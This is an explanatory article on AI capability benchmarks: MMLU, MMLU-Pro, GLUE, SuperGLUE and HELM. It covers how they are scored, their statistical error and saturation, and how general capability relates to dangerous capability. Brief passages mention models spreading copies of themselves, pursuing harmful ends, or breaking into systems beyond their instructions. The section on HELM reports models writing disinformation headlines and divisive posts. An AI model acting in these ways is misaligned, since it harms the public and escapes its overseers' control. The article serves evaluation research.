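# General-capability benchmarks for AI: what HELM, MMLU and their successors measure, and what they say about danger

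## What is a general-capability benchmark, and what does its score mean?

A general-capability benchmark is a fixed set of tasks from many subjects or skills, with a fixed way of scoring the answers. Researchers use these benchmarks to compare large language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, and to judge how able a model is overall rather than at one job. Two well-known examples are MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects from 2020, and HELM, a Stanford project that runs many models on the same tests under the same conditions. Developers report benchmark scores when they release a model. People also cite the scores in arguments about safety, because a model that gets better at most things may also get better at helping with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. How useful a general score is for judging that risk depends on what goes into the score.

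### From one question to a score

MMLU's high-school mathematics material includes this question: how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100? The options are 75, 76, 22 and 23, and the right answer is 76. A single question or task in a benchmark is called an item.

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU and tested it on GPT-3, an OpenAI model of that year. The prompt, or text given to the model, named the subject, showed up to five questions on that subject with their answers, and ended with the question GPT-3 had to answer, its four options and the word "Answer:". A language model assigns probabilities to possible next pieces of text, so the researchers took whichever of the letters A, B, C and D had the highest probability as GPT-3's answer. The benchmark score is the share of the 14,079 test questions answered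 correctly. Working earns no credit, and an answer counts the same whether its probability was barely above the others or close to 1.

Few-shot prompting means putting a few solved examples into the prompt. The examples show the model what form of answer to give, without retraining it, and can raise its score. The largest GPT-3 scored 43.9% with them and about 37.7% without them.

Those figures should be compared with the chance level, the score expected from random guessing, which is 25% when each question has four options. The three smaller versions of GPT-3 scored between 24.9% and 26.0%, essentially no better than guessing. Even 43.9% is less impressive than it sounds, because a student who knew a quarter of the answers and guessed the rest would score about the same.

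The prompt is one part of the test setup, along with the tools a model may use, how much it may reason before answering, and the code that marks the answers. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from an international network of government evaluators, says the marking should always be the same for every model. The prompt can differ if the purpose is to find out what each model can do, because a prompt that works badly on one model reveals little about that model's ability. Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for the effort to bring out a model's performance. Identical prompts make models easier to compare but may be unfair to some of them, while results from tailored prompts depend on how hard the evaluator tried with each model.

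Saturation and contamination can make a score less informative over time. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found the leading 15 models within just over four percentage points of one another on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Contamination occurs when test questions or answers appear in a model's training data, so that a high score may reflect memory instead of skill.

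### How much of a lead is luck?

A model that gets 90% on a benchmark would have scored slightly differently on another set of questions about the same subjects, because some sets happen to suit a model better than others. Statisticians call this variation sampling error.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger pool that nobody has seen. Let p be the share of correct answers. Each answer is then a 1 with probability p and a 0 otherwise, and the variance of such an answer is p(1 − p). Averaging n independent answers divides the variance by n. The square root turns the result back into the units of the score and gives the standard error:

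SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

About 95% of the time, the score a model would get on the whole pool is within 1.96 standard errors of the score it got on the test. The table shows this margin for a model that scores 90% on both MMLU and a 198-question test, the length of GPQA Diamond, which is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| | MMLU (14,079 questions) | 198-question test |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of one score | 0.25 points | 2.1 points |
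| 95% interval | 89.5% to 90.5% | 85.8% to 94.2% |
| Questions in a one-point lead | about 141 | about 2 |
| Standard error of the gap between two such models | 0.36 points | 3.0 points |

The last row is larger than the first because both scores carry error. A one-point lead on MMLU is nearly three times the standard error in the last row, so two equally able models would produce a gap that big in only about one in 200 comparisons. On the shorter test, they would do so in about three out of four. A test needs roughly 6,900 questions for a one-point lead at this score level to pass the usual 95% threshold.

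An evaluator who has both models' answers to each question can measure the gap between them somewhat more precisely. Models tend to get the same questions wrong, so Miller recommends taking the difference between the two models' scores on each question and calculating the standard error of those differences. If the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the gap falls to that of a single score, which is 0.25 points on MMLU and 2.1 on the short test. A one-point lead on the short test's 198 questions is still too small to distinguish from chance.

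The formula can also understate the standard error, because it assumes that questions are independent. Many benchmarks ask several questions about the same passage of text, and a model that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong. DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. When Miller accounted for this grouping in real results from Anthropic's models, the standard error was about three times as large.

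*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes accuracy on the exact questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions. For the exact questions, the only uncertainty comes from the model's inconsistency when it answers the same question again. Estimating accuracy on the wider universe adds uncertainty about which questions happened to be chosen, so the error bars are larger. Two models can therefore differ reliably on a benchmark without good evidence that they differ on the kind of question it contains. Most people who quote a score mean the wider claim, for which the larger error bars are the right ones.

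These calculations don't account for mistakes in the test setup. Stanford HAI reports that MMLU scores shift by around 4–5% with changes to the prompt, far more than a standard error of 0.25 points. Adding questions narrows the interval but doesn't correct for a bad prompt or a contaminated test. Published results also often lack an interval. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 papers on language-model benchmarks, found that statistical testing was rare. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) gives the review's figure: 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

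A gap that is unlikely to be luck still needs interpreting. In *AI Measurement Science*, Truong and Koyejo (2025) consider GPT-4 scoring 86% on MMLU and Claude scoring 84%. By the formula above, that gap is between four and five standard errors, so sampling error is unlikely to explain it. Truong and Koyejo still would not conclude that GPT-4 is more capable, because MMLU might measure factual knowledge, test-taking skill, or a mixture of abilities that no single number describes well. They compare a score to the height of mercury in a thermometer, which people accept as a measure of temperature because they understand how heat expands mercury. Nobody has an equally good account of how capability produces MMLU scores.

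*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that researchers cannot observe a capability directly and have to infer it. They usually do this by checking whether different tests agree. If several mathematics benchmarks measure mathematical reasoning, their scores should rise and fall together, and should correlate more strongly with one another than with scores on tests of something else. Researchers infer general capability in the same way, but the inference is more ambitious because it assumes that models that do well on one kind of task tend to do well on unrelated ones.

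### Why broad tests appeared

Researchers wanted a single broad score before MMLU existed. In 2018 most systems for understanding language did one job each and struggled with text unlike their training data. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) assembled nine tasks on English sentences from existing datasets. In one task the system judges whether a sentence is grammatical, in another whether a film review is positive, and in several whether one sentence follows from another. Some tasks have very little training data (one has 634 examples), so that a system would do well only if it applied what it had learned elsewhere. The overall score is the average of the task scores.

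Scores on GLUE rose quickly. Early versions of GPT and BERT, two of the first models to learn from large amounts of ordinary text before being adapted to particular tasks, scored 72.8 and 80.2. By July 2019, a little over a year after GLUE came out, the best system scored 88.4, above the estimated 87.1 for people without special expertise. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) reported these figures and introduced a harder replacement with eight tasks. But it also reported that models scored 0.42 on a diagnostic set that experts had written to test logic and grammar, while people averaged 0.80.

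When SuperGLUE was released, the best system scored 71.5 and people scored 89.8. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in 2020 that performance was "essentially human-level" again after about a year. That is fair if it means close to human level, since Google's T5 reached 89.3, according to *How not to Lie with a Benchmark* (2021). Passing the human score took about 20 months. *DeBERTa* (2020) records that Microsoft's model of the same name did so on 29 December 2020, with a score of 89.9.

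DeBERTa's 0.1-point lead over the human baseline on SuperGLUE is small enough to be noise. SuperGLUE gives its eight tasks equal weight, for lack of a fairer rule, although one has 10,000 test questions and another only 146. On the small task, which asks what a pronoun refers to, DeBERTa scored 95.9%, with a standard error of about 1.6 points. Since the task counts for an eighth of the overall average, it alone contributes about 0.2 points of standard error to that average, twice the lead. DeBERTa was ahead of the human baseline on three tasks and behind on five, including the pronoun task, where people had a perfect score. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* noted that beating the human average across the suite does not mean beating people on every task. The human baseline also often came from crowd workers who had done a short training exercise, so "human level" here does not mean expert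 level.

By then the two benchmarks had taken on a larger role, and *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) describes how GLUE came to serve as a general marker of progress in language processing. Hendrycks and colleagues instead concluded from the near-human scores that the tests were missing something, because models were clearly still far below people in understanding language as a whole. Part of the gap was the specialised knowledge that models pick up from books and websites, and they created MMLU to try to test it.

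### Ability, danger and conduct

A broad average was never meant to measure whether a model is dangerous. General capability, dangerous capability and conduct are separate ideas. General capability is how well a model does across many unrelated tasks. A dangerous capability is an ability that could enable severe harm. Conduct, which researchers often call propensity, is what a model tends to do with its abilities.

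In computer security, for example, a general benchmark might test whether a model can fix a bug in a program. A test of dangerous capability might measure whether the model can break into a practice copy of a company network. An evaluator studying conduct would check whether the model refuses when a criminal asks for help, or whether it breaks into systems not mentioned in its instructions.

In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) based their proposals for safety testing on the last two ideas. They listed nine dangerous capabilities, including cyber-offence, weapons acquisition and a model's ability to spread copies of itself. They left out many generally useful skills, such as browsing the internet and understanding text, while accepting that these could also contribute to harm. But their list includes planning over long periods and building AI systems,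 which a test of general capability could reasonably include too. So there is some overlap between general and dangerous capability because of how people define the terms.

A model's conduct is easier to separate from its capability, at least in theory. Shevlane and colleagues suggest treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it or that it pursues harmful ends itself. Under this approach, good conduct is a reason to think the harm will not happen, but it needs its own evidence, which a high MMLU score does not provide.

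A single score can mix up what a model knows with what it is willing to answer. For example, a model that refuses a question about pathogens may get the same zero as one that does not know the answer. NAAIMES therefore asks evaluators to record whether a model's safeguards were on during a test and any attempts to get around them.

Low scores are harder to interpret than high ones. Barring a lucky guess or a leaked answer, a success shows that the model can do the task under at least one setup. A failure might come from a lack of ability, a refusal, or a prompt that did not suit the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that because performance depends so heavily on the particular examples and prompt, it is difficult to prove with high confidence that a system cannot perform certain dangerous tasks.

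## How does MMLU test knowledge across 57 subjects?

MMLU is a collection of 15,908 existing exam questions, each with four options and one marked answer. Hendrycks and colleagues had graduate and undergraduate students gather them from free online sources. Some are practice questions for the US medical licensing exam and the Graduate Record Examination, which many American universities use for admissions. Others came from undergraduate courses and material for readers of Oxford University Press books.

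The 57 subjects range from elementary mathematics to professional law, and some fields appear at several levels. High-school psychology has questions like those in Advanced Placement exams, which American pupils can take for university credit. Professional psychology uses practice questions for the psychologists' licensing exam. Every subject has at least 100 test questions. Five more per subject serve as solved examples in the prompt, and researchers can use another 1,540 in total to adjust their settings without using the test questions.

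### One medical question

A question in professional medicine describes a 63-year-old man with a painful, swollen left leg, back pain and a recent weight loss of 9 kg. Scans show a mass in his pancreas, tumours in his liver and a clot in a leg vein. The options for the most likely cause of his symptoms are (A) carcinoid syndrome, (B) blood that clots too easily because of advanced cancer, (C) multiple endocrine neoplasia, and (D) an aneurysm of the artery to the spleen that has sent clots into the left leg.

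The answer is B. A candidate who knows that pancreatic cancer often causes clots can pick it directly. A candidate can also reach it by elimination. A and C involve hormone-producing tumours, and the man has no typical signs of excess hormones. An aneurysm would send clots down the arteries, but his clot is in a vein.

GPT-3's answer was the most probable of the four letters, so it never wrote a diagnosis. Suppose A got 10%, B 35%, C 15% and D 20%, with the other 20% spread over other tokens (pieces of text). The model then gets the mark for B. The other tokens would not count even if one of them were more probable than B. This method takes little compute and works on models that are bad at following instructions. But it gives a model no chance to work through the case in writing, so most testers now let the model reason first and then use a program to find the final letter in its text.

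### First results and the correction for guessing

A raw score includes lucky guesses. To remove them, suppose a model knows the answers to a share s of the questions and guesses at random among k options on the rest. Its expected score a is then

a = s + (1 − s)/k

and solving for s gives

s = (a − 1/k)/(1 − 1/k)

GPT-3 scored 43.9% on questions with four options, so its corrected score is (0.439 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25) = 0.252, or about 25%. The table shows the other results from 2020 with the same correction.

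| | MMLU score | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, three smaller versions | 24.9% to 26.0% | about 0% to 1% |
| Crowd workers without special training | 34.5% | 12.7% |
| GPT-3, largest version | 43.9% | 25.2% |
| UnifiedQA | 48.9% | 31.9% |
| Estimated expert level | 89.8% | 86.4% |

Scores depended on more than a model's size. Among the GPT-3 models, only the largest scored clearly above chance. It had 175 billion parameters, the internal numbers a model adjusts as it learns. UnifiedQA, the best model of the time, had 11 billion. Its advantage was extra training on other sets of questions and answers, and even a version with 60 million parameters scored 29.3%, above GPT-3 models many times its size.

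A model may be able to rule out some options without being able to identify the right one, and the correction ignores this partial knowledge. Suppose a model could never identify the answer outright but could always eliminate two wrong options out of the four. By guessing between the other two, it would score 50%. Its corrected score would be about 33%, the same as that of a model that could identify a third of the answers and guessed at random on the rest.

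In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) measured how much elimination helps. They grouped questions on the same topic, put all the options into one list, and asked models to match each question to its answer. A model that had relied on ruling out weak options should do worse in this format than one that recognises the right answer, whose score should hold steady. On MMLU-Pro, with three questions and 30 options per group, the small model Qwen2.5-7B fell from 42.6% to 25.0%. Google's much stronger Gemini 3.8 Flash fell only from 89.8% to 88.6%, a drop within the method's noise. Elimination therefore inflates low scores much more than high ones.

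### Where the human figures come from

The crowd workers were people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They took the test and scored 34.5%. The expert figure of 89.8% is an estimate, since no panel of experts took MMLU.

Hendrycks and colleagues instead looked for the 95th-percentile score among people who took the real exams behind the questions. For the US medical licensing exam, this was around 87%. They made an educated guess where they had no such figure, then combined the results into one estimate of 89.8%. They don't say how many of the 57 subjects needed a guess, but some must have, because there is no professional exam with published percentiles for the miscellaneous category, which includes pop culture, or for moral scenarios, which comes from an earlier AI research dataset. The method is not precise enough to justify the decimal in the estimate.

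The estimate also combines high scores that no single person has in every subject. Someone at the 95th percentile in medicine is unlikely to be there in law, chemistry and European history too, so a model that scores 90% has broader exam knowledge than any individual. However, the estimate is based on strong exam candidates, many of whom have yet to practise the profession. Stanford HAI relies on this kind of estimate when it reports that the best models now meet or exceed the human level on MMLU.

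### Uneven knowledge and misplaced confidence

GPT-3's scores ranged from 69% in US foreign policy to 26% in college chemistry. Nine of its ten worst subjects involved mathematics or calculation. It did better on college mathematics (35.0%) than on elementary mathematics (29.9%), although students learn elementary mathematics first. It could state the rule for the order of operations but completed "(1 + 1) × 2 =" with 3. It also scored poorly on law and morality. An attempt to improve performance in law had limited success, with a smaller model reaching only 36.1% on professional law after training on about 1.6 million case summaries.

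GPT-3's confidence was also a poor indicator of whether it was right. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so it is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. Hendrycks and colleagues compared GPT-3's average confidence with its accuracy in each subject and found gaps of up to 24 percentage points. Solved examples in the prompt reduced the largest gap to 14. In one case GPT-3 assigned a 97.5% probability to the answer that human body cells contain 23 chromosomes, when they contain 46, in 23 pairs.

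The MMLU score doesn't measure whether a model signals its doubts. A model that does is much more useful to a doctor than one that is wrong equally often but always sounds certain. If both are wrong 10% of the time, both would score 90%.

### What MMLU-Pro changed

By 2024 many of the best models scored between 86% and 87% on MMLU, which made them hard to tell apart. In *MMLU-Pro*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) suspected three causes: having only three wrong options per question left room for shortcuts, most questions required knowledge more than reasoning, and some answer keys were wrong.

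MMLU-Pro merged MMLU's 57 subjects into 14 and ran eight small models on the questions. It removed as too easy any question that more than four models got right, which cut 5,886 questions, or 42% of the total. The filter removed 60% of the business questions but only 16% of those in mathematics, so the filter itself shifted the test towards calculation. MMLU-Pro then added problems from a website of science and engineering exercises and from two existing sets of university-level problems.

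Next, OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo wrote more wrong options, raising the usual number of options from four to ten. Some of the new options turned out to be correct, so Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro looked for such cases, and human experts reviewed them and removed the faulty options. The finished benchmark has 12,032 questions, 83% with ten options and the rest with fewer, which puts the chance level at about 11%. A raw score of 50% corresponds to 44% after correcting for guessing, compared with 33% on MMLU.

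MMLU-Pro separated models better than MMLU did. OpenAI's GPT-4o led GPT-4-Turbo by about one point on MMLU and by nine on MMLU-Pro. Step-by-step reasoning also helped more on MMLU-Pro, where GPT-4o scored 72.6% with it and 53.5% when it answered immediately. On MMLU, step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4o's score by only 1.5 points and lowered the scores of some smaller models.

MMLU-Pro is still largely a test of knowledge, though. Experts who examined 120 of GPT-4o's mistakes attributed 39% to faulty reasoning, 35% to missing knowledge and 12% to calculation errors. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, compared scores from the two stages of training. Developers first train a model on huge amounts of text, then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. The second stage should raise scores a lot on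 a benchmark that mostly measures reasoning. Among models that anyone can download, it did so on hard mathematics problems, but on MMLU-Pro, models that had gone through only the first stage already scored close to the best that others reached after the second.

### Scores from 2020 to 2026

The highest scores on both tests rose quickly and then levelled off.

| Date | Model | MMLU | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
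| 2020 | GPT-3 | 43.9% | |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 86.4% | |
| Mid-2024 | GPT-4o | 88.7% | 72.6% |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | | 90.1% |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | | 92.4% |

Wang and colleagues described MMLU as saturated at 90% or more when they presented their work in late 2024 at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. MMLU-Pro was saturated too within about a year. The last two rows come from Vals AI's *MMLU Pro* (2026), a ranking of 138 models by a company that runs its own tests. The leading score rose by nearly 18 points between mid-2024 and November 2025, but by only 2.3 over the next ten months. Vals AI no longer tests new models on the benchmark, so it has no results for the strongest models released since.

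Different testers can report different scores for the same model. OpenAI's o1 scored 89.3% in the ranking that Stanford HAI used and 83.5% in Vals AI's. This difference is about twice the gap between first and tenth place on the Vals AI list. One reason may be that testers set up the test and average its results differently. Because scores can vary this much, a small lead means little unless the same tester measured both models.

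In January 2026, Artificial Analysis, another independent tester, dropped MMLU-Pro from the index it uses to rank models. In its last results, published in *MMLU-Pro Benchmark*, Gemini 3 Pro scored 89.8% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 89.5%. *New Artificial Analysis benchmark...*, from the news site The Decoder, reports that the company replaced MMLU-Pro and two other tests with ones covering factual knowledge and made-up answers, practical tasks from 44 occupations, and research problems in physics. The top score in the index fell from 73 to 50 because the tests were harder. The index has changed again since then, and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists nine tests in the current version, none of them multiple-choice.

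### What an average over 57 subjects conceals

Two models with nearly the same average score can perform very differently in individual subjects, so the average may be little help in choosing between them for a particular job. Wang and colleagues reported that InternMath-20B-Plus, a model specialised in mathematics, scored 37.1% on MMLU-Pro, while Meta's general-purpose Llama-2-70B scored 37.5%. InternMath scored 56.1% in mathematics to Llama's 26.8%, but 20.5% in history to Llama's 45.9%.

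A high average limits such differences but doesn't rule them out. A model with perfect scores in 12 of 14 equally weighted subjects and 44% in the other two would still average 92%.

The average also depends on how many questions each subject has. Law supplies about 13% of MMLU's questions and engineering about 1%. These shares reflect which questions students could find online more than any view about which fields matter. A 20-point improvement in law raises the overall score by 2.5 points, while the same improvement in engineering raises it by 0.2. Vals AI avoids this problem on MMLU-Pro by averaging the 14 subject scores, though weighting subjects equally is also a choice about how much each should count.

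Scores for individual subjects are useful, but imprecise. With 100 questions, a score of 50% has a standard error of 5 points and a score of 90% has a standard error of 3, so only large differences mean much. The subject names can also mislead. A high score in MMLU's virology or computer security subject might look relevant to biological or cyber risk, but the sample virology question from Hendrycks and colleagues is about diabetic patients with heart disease and asks for the relative risk in two groups. A model can answer it with basic statistics and no knowledge of viruses.

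### Does passing the exam show professional competence?

MMLU arguably tests part of what a professional needs to know. Many of its questions resemble those on licensing exams, and a model that scores near chance in medicine lacks knowledge that a doctor needs. If a model scores above 90% but still fails at the job, ignorance of textbook facts is unlikely to be the reason.

However, exam scores are weaker evidence of job skills for a model than for a person. A medical graduate who passes a written exam has usually also spent years examining patients under supervision, so the exam can be a fair guide to skills it doesn't test. A language model may have learned the same facts from text without acquiring those skills. Epoch AI, the research group behind the data in Our World in Data's *Highest MMLU score achieved by an AI model, by country of origin* (2026), describes many MMLU questions as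 requiring test-takers to recall facts, use definitions or do light reasoning, much like standardised tests.

The question about the man with the swollen leg leaves out most of a doctor's work. Someone has already taken his history, examined him, ordered the right scans, interpreted the images and narrowed the possible explanations to four, one of which is correct. A doctor would have to do all of this, then tell the patient and decide on treatment. The law questions have a similar gap. Hendrycks and colleagues note that legal understanding includes giving answers with stipulations and explanations, but a model is scored in professional law only on the letter it chooses. Tests of real work are designed to cover more of the job.

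Professionals also have to notice when none of the obvious explanations fits. Eltahir and colleagues tested something close to this by deleting the correct answers to some questions and telling models they could reply "none". On a reading test, seven of the eight downloadable models still chose one of the remaining answers for at least 87% of the altered questions. The strongest model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, did so for 17% of them, but for 54% on a set of expert medical questions with images. Adding "none of these" as an option to each question on the reading test made every model better at spotting missing answers, though most also rejected more correct answers. The models had to answer without extended reasoning, so they might do better with it. An ordinary MMLU score doesn't measure this skill, because every question includes an answer marked as correct.

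## How does HELM measure more than accuracy?

An MMLU score measures only accuracy. Someone choosing a model may also want to know how fast it runs, how reliable its confidence is, and how often it produces abusive text. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) introduced HELM, a project from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) that measures these things together. The researchers tested 30 models on the same tasks with the same prompts, and took up to seven measurements on each task.

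### Choosing what to test

For HELM, Liang and colleagues first listed what people might want to test, then chose a manageable part of that list and recorded what they had left out. GLUE and most later collections started from existing datasets instead.

One half of the list covers uses of a model. Each use combines a task, a language and a kind of text, including who wrote it and when. One example is answering questions about English clinical notes written by present-day doctors. The tasks come from the topics of a 2022 conference on language processing. The other half covers qualities that people want in a model. Liang and colleagues collected more than 30 of these from AI conferences, including accuracy, privacy and emotional intelligence.

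They then narrowed both the tasks and the qualities. They kept six kinds of task that ordinary users meet, such as answering questions and summarising news. They mostly kept qualities they could measure by sending a model text and examining its output, since outsiders often had no other access. This ruled out interpretability, which requires looking inside the model, and privacy, which requires knowing how developers built it. The seven remaining metrics therefore reflect what was feasible to measure as much as what matters most.

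"Holistic Evaluation of Language Models" lists gaps in HELM's coverage, including medical, financial and educational text and all languages other than English. HELM also did not test planning or a model's usefulness for spam and fraud. A hospital could see from this list that a high HELM score was not evidence that a model could handle clinical notes.

### One anatomy question, several measurements

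Each HELM result combines a scenario, an adaptation procedure and a metric. The scenario is a use of a model, represented by a set of inputs with acceptable answers. The adaptation procedure, which in HELM is few-shot prompting, gets a general-purpose model to do the task. The metric turns the model's outputs into a number.

One of the scenarios is MMLU, which includes an anatomy question about the term for the body's ability to maintain its normal state. The options are anabolism, catabolism, tolerance and homeostasis. During adaptation, HELM puts this question after five solved anatomy questions, in the same kind of prompt that Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-3. The model may return only one token, and the correct one is D, for homeostasis.

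Several metrics then apply to the same question:

- Accuracy is the share of questions the model gets right.
- Calibration error is the gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy.
- Robustness is accuracy when the wording contains typos or other harmless changes, with the worst result counting.
- Fairness is worst-case accuracy after changes such as rewriting the question in African American English or swapping gendered words.
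- Efficiency is mainly the time the model takes to answer.

To get the calibration error, the researchers sort a model's answers by confidence into ten equal groups. In each group b they compare the average confidence, conf(b), with the share of correct answers, acc(b), and then average the gaps:

ECE = (1/10) × Σ |conf(b) − acc(b)|

In an illustrative set of results from Liang and colleagues, a model answers 57.1% of the questions correctly and has a calibration error of 0.221, meaning its confidence is off by about 22 percentage points on average. Its accuracy falls to 55.1% when the questions are changed to test robustness and to 52.4% when they are changed to test fairness.

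The other two metrics, bias and toxicity, need outputs longer than a single letter. One measure of bias is how evenly a model's text mentions different groups. If the text contains five male words and two female ones, the shares are 5/7 and 2/7, and the bias score is 0.214, the distance of each share from one half. The target is the same when a model summarises an article about a men's football match, so some of the measured bias can come from the source text. Toxicity is the share of outputs that an automatic classifier flags as abusive.

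HELM defines accuracy differently in different scenarios. For summarization, it is how much the wording of a model's summary overlaps with that of a reference summary. Stanford HAI's *Language Models are Changing AI. We Need to Understand Them* (2022) reports that human judges rated the reference summaries in standard datasets below the ones that models wrote. A model could therefore lose marks for writing a better summary than the reference.

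### The grid

Sixteen core scenarios and seven metrics make a grid of 112 cells, of which the researchers filled 98.

| Task | Core scenarios | Metrics per scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions in words, or with yes or no | 5 | 7 |
| Answering multiple-choice questions, including MMLU | 4 | 5 (no bias or toxicity) |
| Ranking search results | 2 | 7 |
| Summarising news | 2 | 4 (no calibration, robustness or fairness) |
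| Judging whether film reviews are positive | 1 | 7 |
| Detecting toxic comments | 1 | 7 |
| Sorting other text, such as bank customers' queries | 1 | 7 |

Most of the 14 empty cells represent measurements that would make no sense, such as the toxicity of a multiple-choice answer like "D". The researchers left the others empty because they doubted the measurement would be valid. For instance, it is hard to say how a good summary should change when the article contains typos.

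Another 26 scenarios make up seven targeted evaluations, which test particular skills and harms in more depth. Three cover language understanding, knowledge and reasoning. The other four cover copying of copyrighted text, disinformation, social bias and toxic output.

The 30 models came from 12 organisations, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. Before HELM, models had been tested on an average of only 17.9% of the core scenarios. The original papers for Google's T5 and an early Anthropic model had no test datasets in common. HELM raised the average coverage to 96.0%, and technical problems prevented the rest. This took more than 17 million queries, about $38,000 in fees for commercial models and 19,500 hours of processor time for the open ones.

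To limit the cost, Liang and colleagues used at most 1,000 test questions per scenario. For a score of 50% on 1,000 questions, the standard error is 1.6 points, so small gaps between models in a single scenario mean little. They also gave every model the same simple prompts, although the best prompt format differed between models.

### Did the extra metrics add anything?

Across HELM's core scenarios, robustness and fairness correlated very strongly with accuracy, so they added less information than their status as separate metrics suggests. This is partly because HELM measures both as accuracy on altered questions, so a model that gets few of the original questions right can't do well on either. Still, some accurate models lost far more accuracy than others when the wording changed.

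Calibration was more informative because a model's accuracy did not reliably predict it. More accurate models were better calibrated on OpenBookQA, a test of basic science and common sense, but worse calibrated on HellaSwag, which tests common sense by asking for the most plausible continuation of a passage. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 had the highest HellaSwag accuracy, at 81.5%, but a calibration error of 0.286.

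Models that scored better on fairness tended to mention men and women less evenly, which is a form of bias that HELM measures. Efforts to fix one problem could therefore leave the other unchanged or make it worse. Liang and colleagues caution, however, that the validity of their bias measures is largely unverified.

Toxic output was rare in the core scenarios, but this low rate was a poor guide to how a model would respond when provoked. In the targeted tests, YaLM, a model from the Russian company Yandex, produced toxic text in 15.7% of its responses to toxic prompts and 2.8% of its responses to other prompts.

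Some harms were more common in the more accurate models. Long verbatim copying from books was uncommon overall, but the models that did most of it were among the most accurate, and some could reproduce passages from the Harry Potter books. BBQ, a test of social stereotypes, includes questions that can't be answered from the text. On these, only the three most accurate models leaned towards common stereotypes, while the others leaned the opposite way. These results come from a few models of one period, but they are a reason not to assume that more accurate models are less harmful.

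### What the 2022 results showed about better models

The most accurate model was text-davinci-002, which did better in more than 90% of its head-to-head comparisons, each between two models on one scenario. A 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and Nvidia came second. Anthropic's model came third with only 52 billion parameters.

The OpenAI and Anthropic models had both been instruction-tuned, meaning they were trained further, often with human feedback, to follow instructions. Apart from some smaller OpenAI models, they were the only ones that Liang and colleagues counted as instruction-tuned. The comparison suggested that this training could make up for a tenfold difference in size, but it was not a controlled experiment. The models also differed in their training data and other details that their developers had not published. Instruction tuning has since become standard, so it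 no longer distinguishes the leading models.

Within every family of models, meaning versions that one developer trained in much the same way, the larger version won more of its accuracy comparisons. Size predicted accuracy poorly between families. All ten models that won more than 55% of their comparisons had at least 50 billion parameters, but the two smallest of these, with about 52 billion each, ranked in the top half of the group, while two of the largest, with 176 and 178 billion, ranked near the bottom. YaLM, with 100 billion, won less than a quarter of its comparisons, perhaps because much of its training text was Russian. With these simple prompts, a model in 2022 seemed to need to be large to rank high, but size did not guarantee a high rank.

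Liang and colleagues also checked whether developers could skip many of these tests and instead measure how well a model predicts text, which is what language models are trained to do. Researchers score these predictions in bits per byte, where a lower number means that the model gave the actual text a higher probability. The scores were a poor guide to accuracy on tasks. GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, was one of the five best at predicting text from several sources, but it was not particularly accurate on the core scenarios. The comparison was imperfect because only some of the models had trained on The Pile, the main collection of text used for it.

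### An early test of disinformation writing

HELM also included an early test of a dangerous use, writing material for a disinformation campaign. No automatic score existed, so Liang and colleagues paid crowd workers to rate the texts, with three workers rating each one. The test covered six models, chosen because they wrote good summaries.

The first task was to write headlines supporting a given claim about COVID-19 or climate change, for example that the virus was man-made. All six models averaged above 3 for supporting the claim, on a scale from 1 to 5 where 3 is neutral. text-davinci-002 did best, scoring 4.2 for support and 4.4 for looking like a real headline.

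The second task was to write social media posts that would set groups against each other or push a religious group to vote a certain way. Scores could range from −1 to 1. For addressing the intended audience, the averages ran from −0.06 to 0.36, and no model was significantly better than the rest. OpenAI's model scored highest for supporting the intended goal, at 0.73, and Anthropic's scored highest for divisiveness, at 0.52. The test used only 11 prompts, so it could have missed moderate differences between models.

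The setup of a test can hide a model's ability. GLM, a model from Tsinghua University, scored −0.58 for writing in the style of a social media post, far below the other models. The researchers read its output and found that it often failed to stop at the end of the post. Somebody running a disinformation campaign could just delete the extra text.

Liang and colleagues recommended treating the results as a lower bound on the risk, because a determined group could use better prompts or train a model for the purpose. But they noted that crowd workers might miss flaws that a disinformation expert would spot, which would make the models look more useful than they were. The ratings cover only the quality of the text, so the researchers suggested studies with real readers to test whether it would change anyone's mind. Stanford HAI's summary described the use of models for disinformation as "not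 yet a slam dunk" and called for regular retesting as models improved.

### Mean win rate and its flaw

HELM gives each model up to 98 numbers, which don't by themselves produce a ranking. Liang and colleagues doubted that any single number could suit everyone's priorities, but they accepted that one could be useful, much as GDP is for an economy. HELM's public leaderboard ranked models by mean win rate, which is the share of other models that a model beats on each scenario, averaged over all scenarios.

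The method avoids adding up scores in different units, such as exact answers and overlap in wording, but it doesn't reflect the size of a win. In 2022 text-davinci-002 led the runner-up by 0.4 points on HellaSwag and by about 26 points on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and each lead counted as one win.

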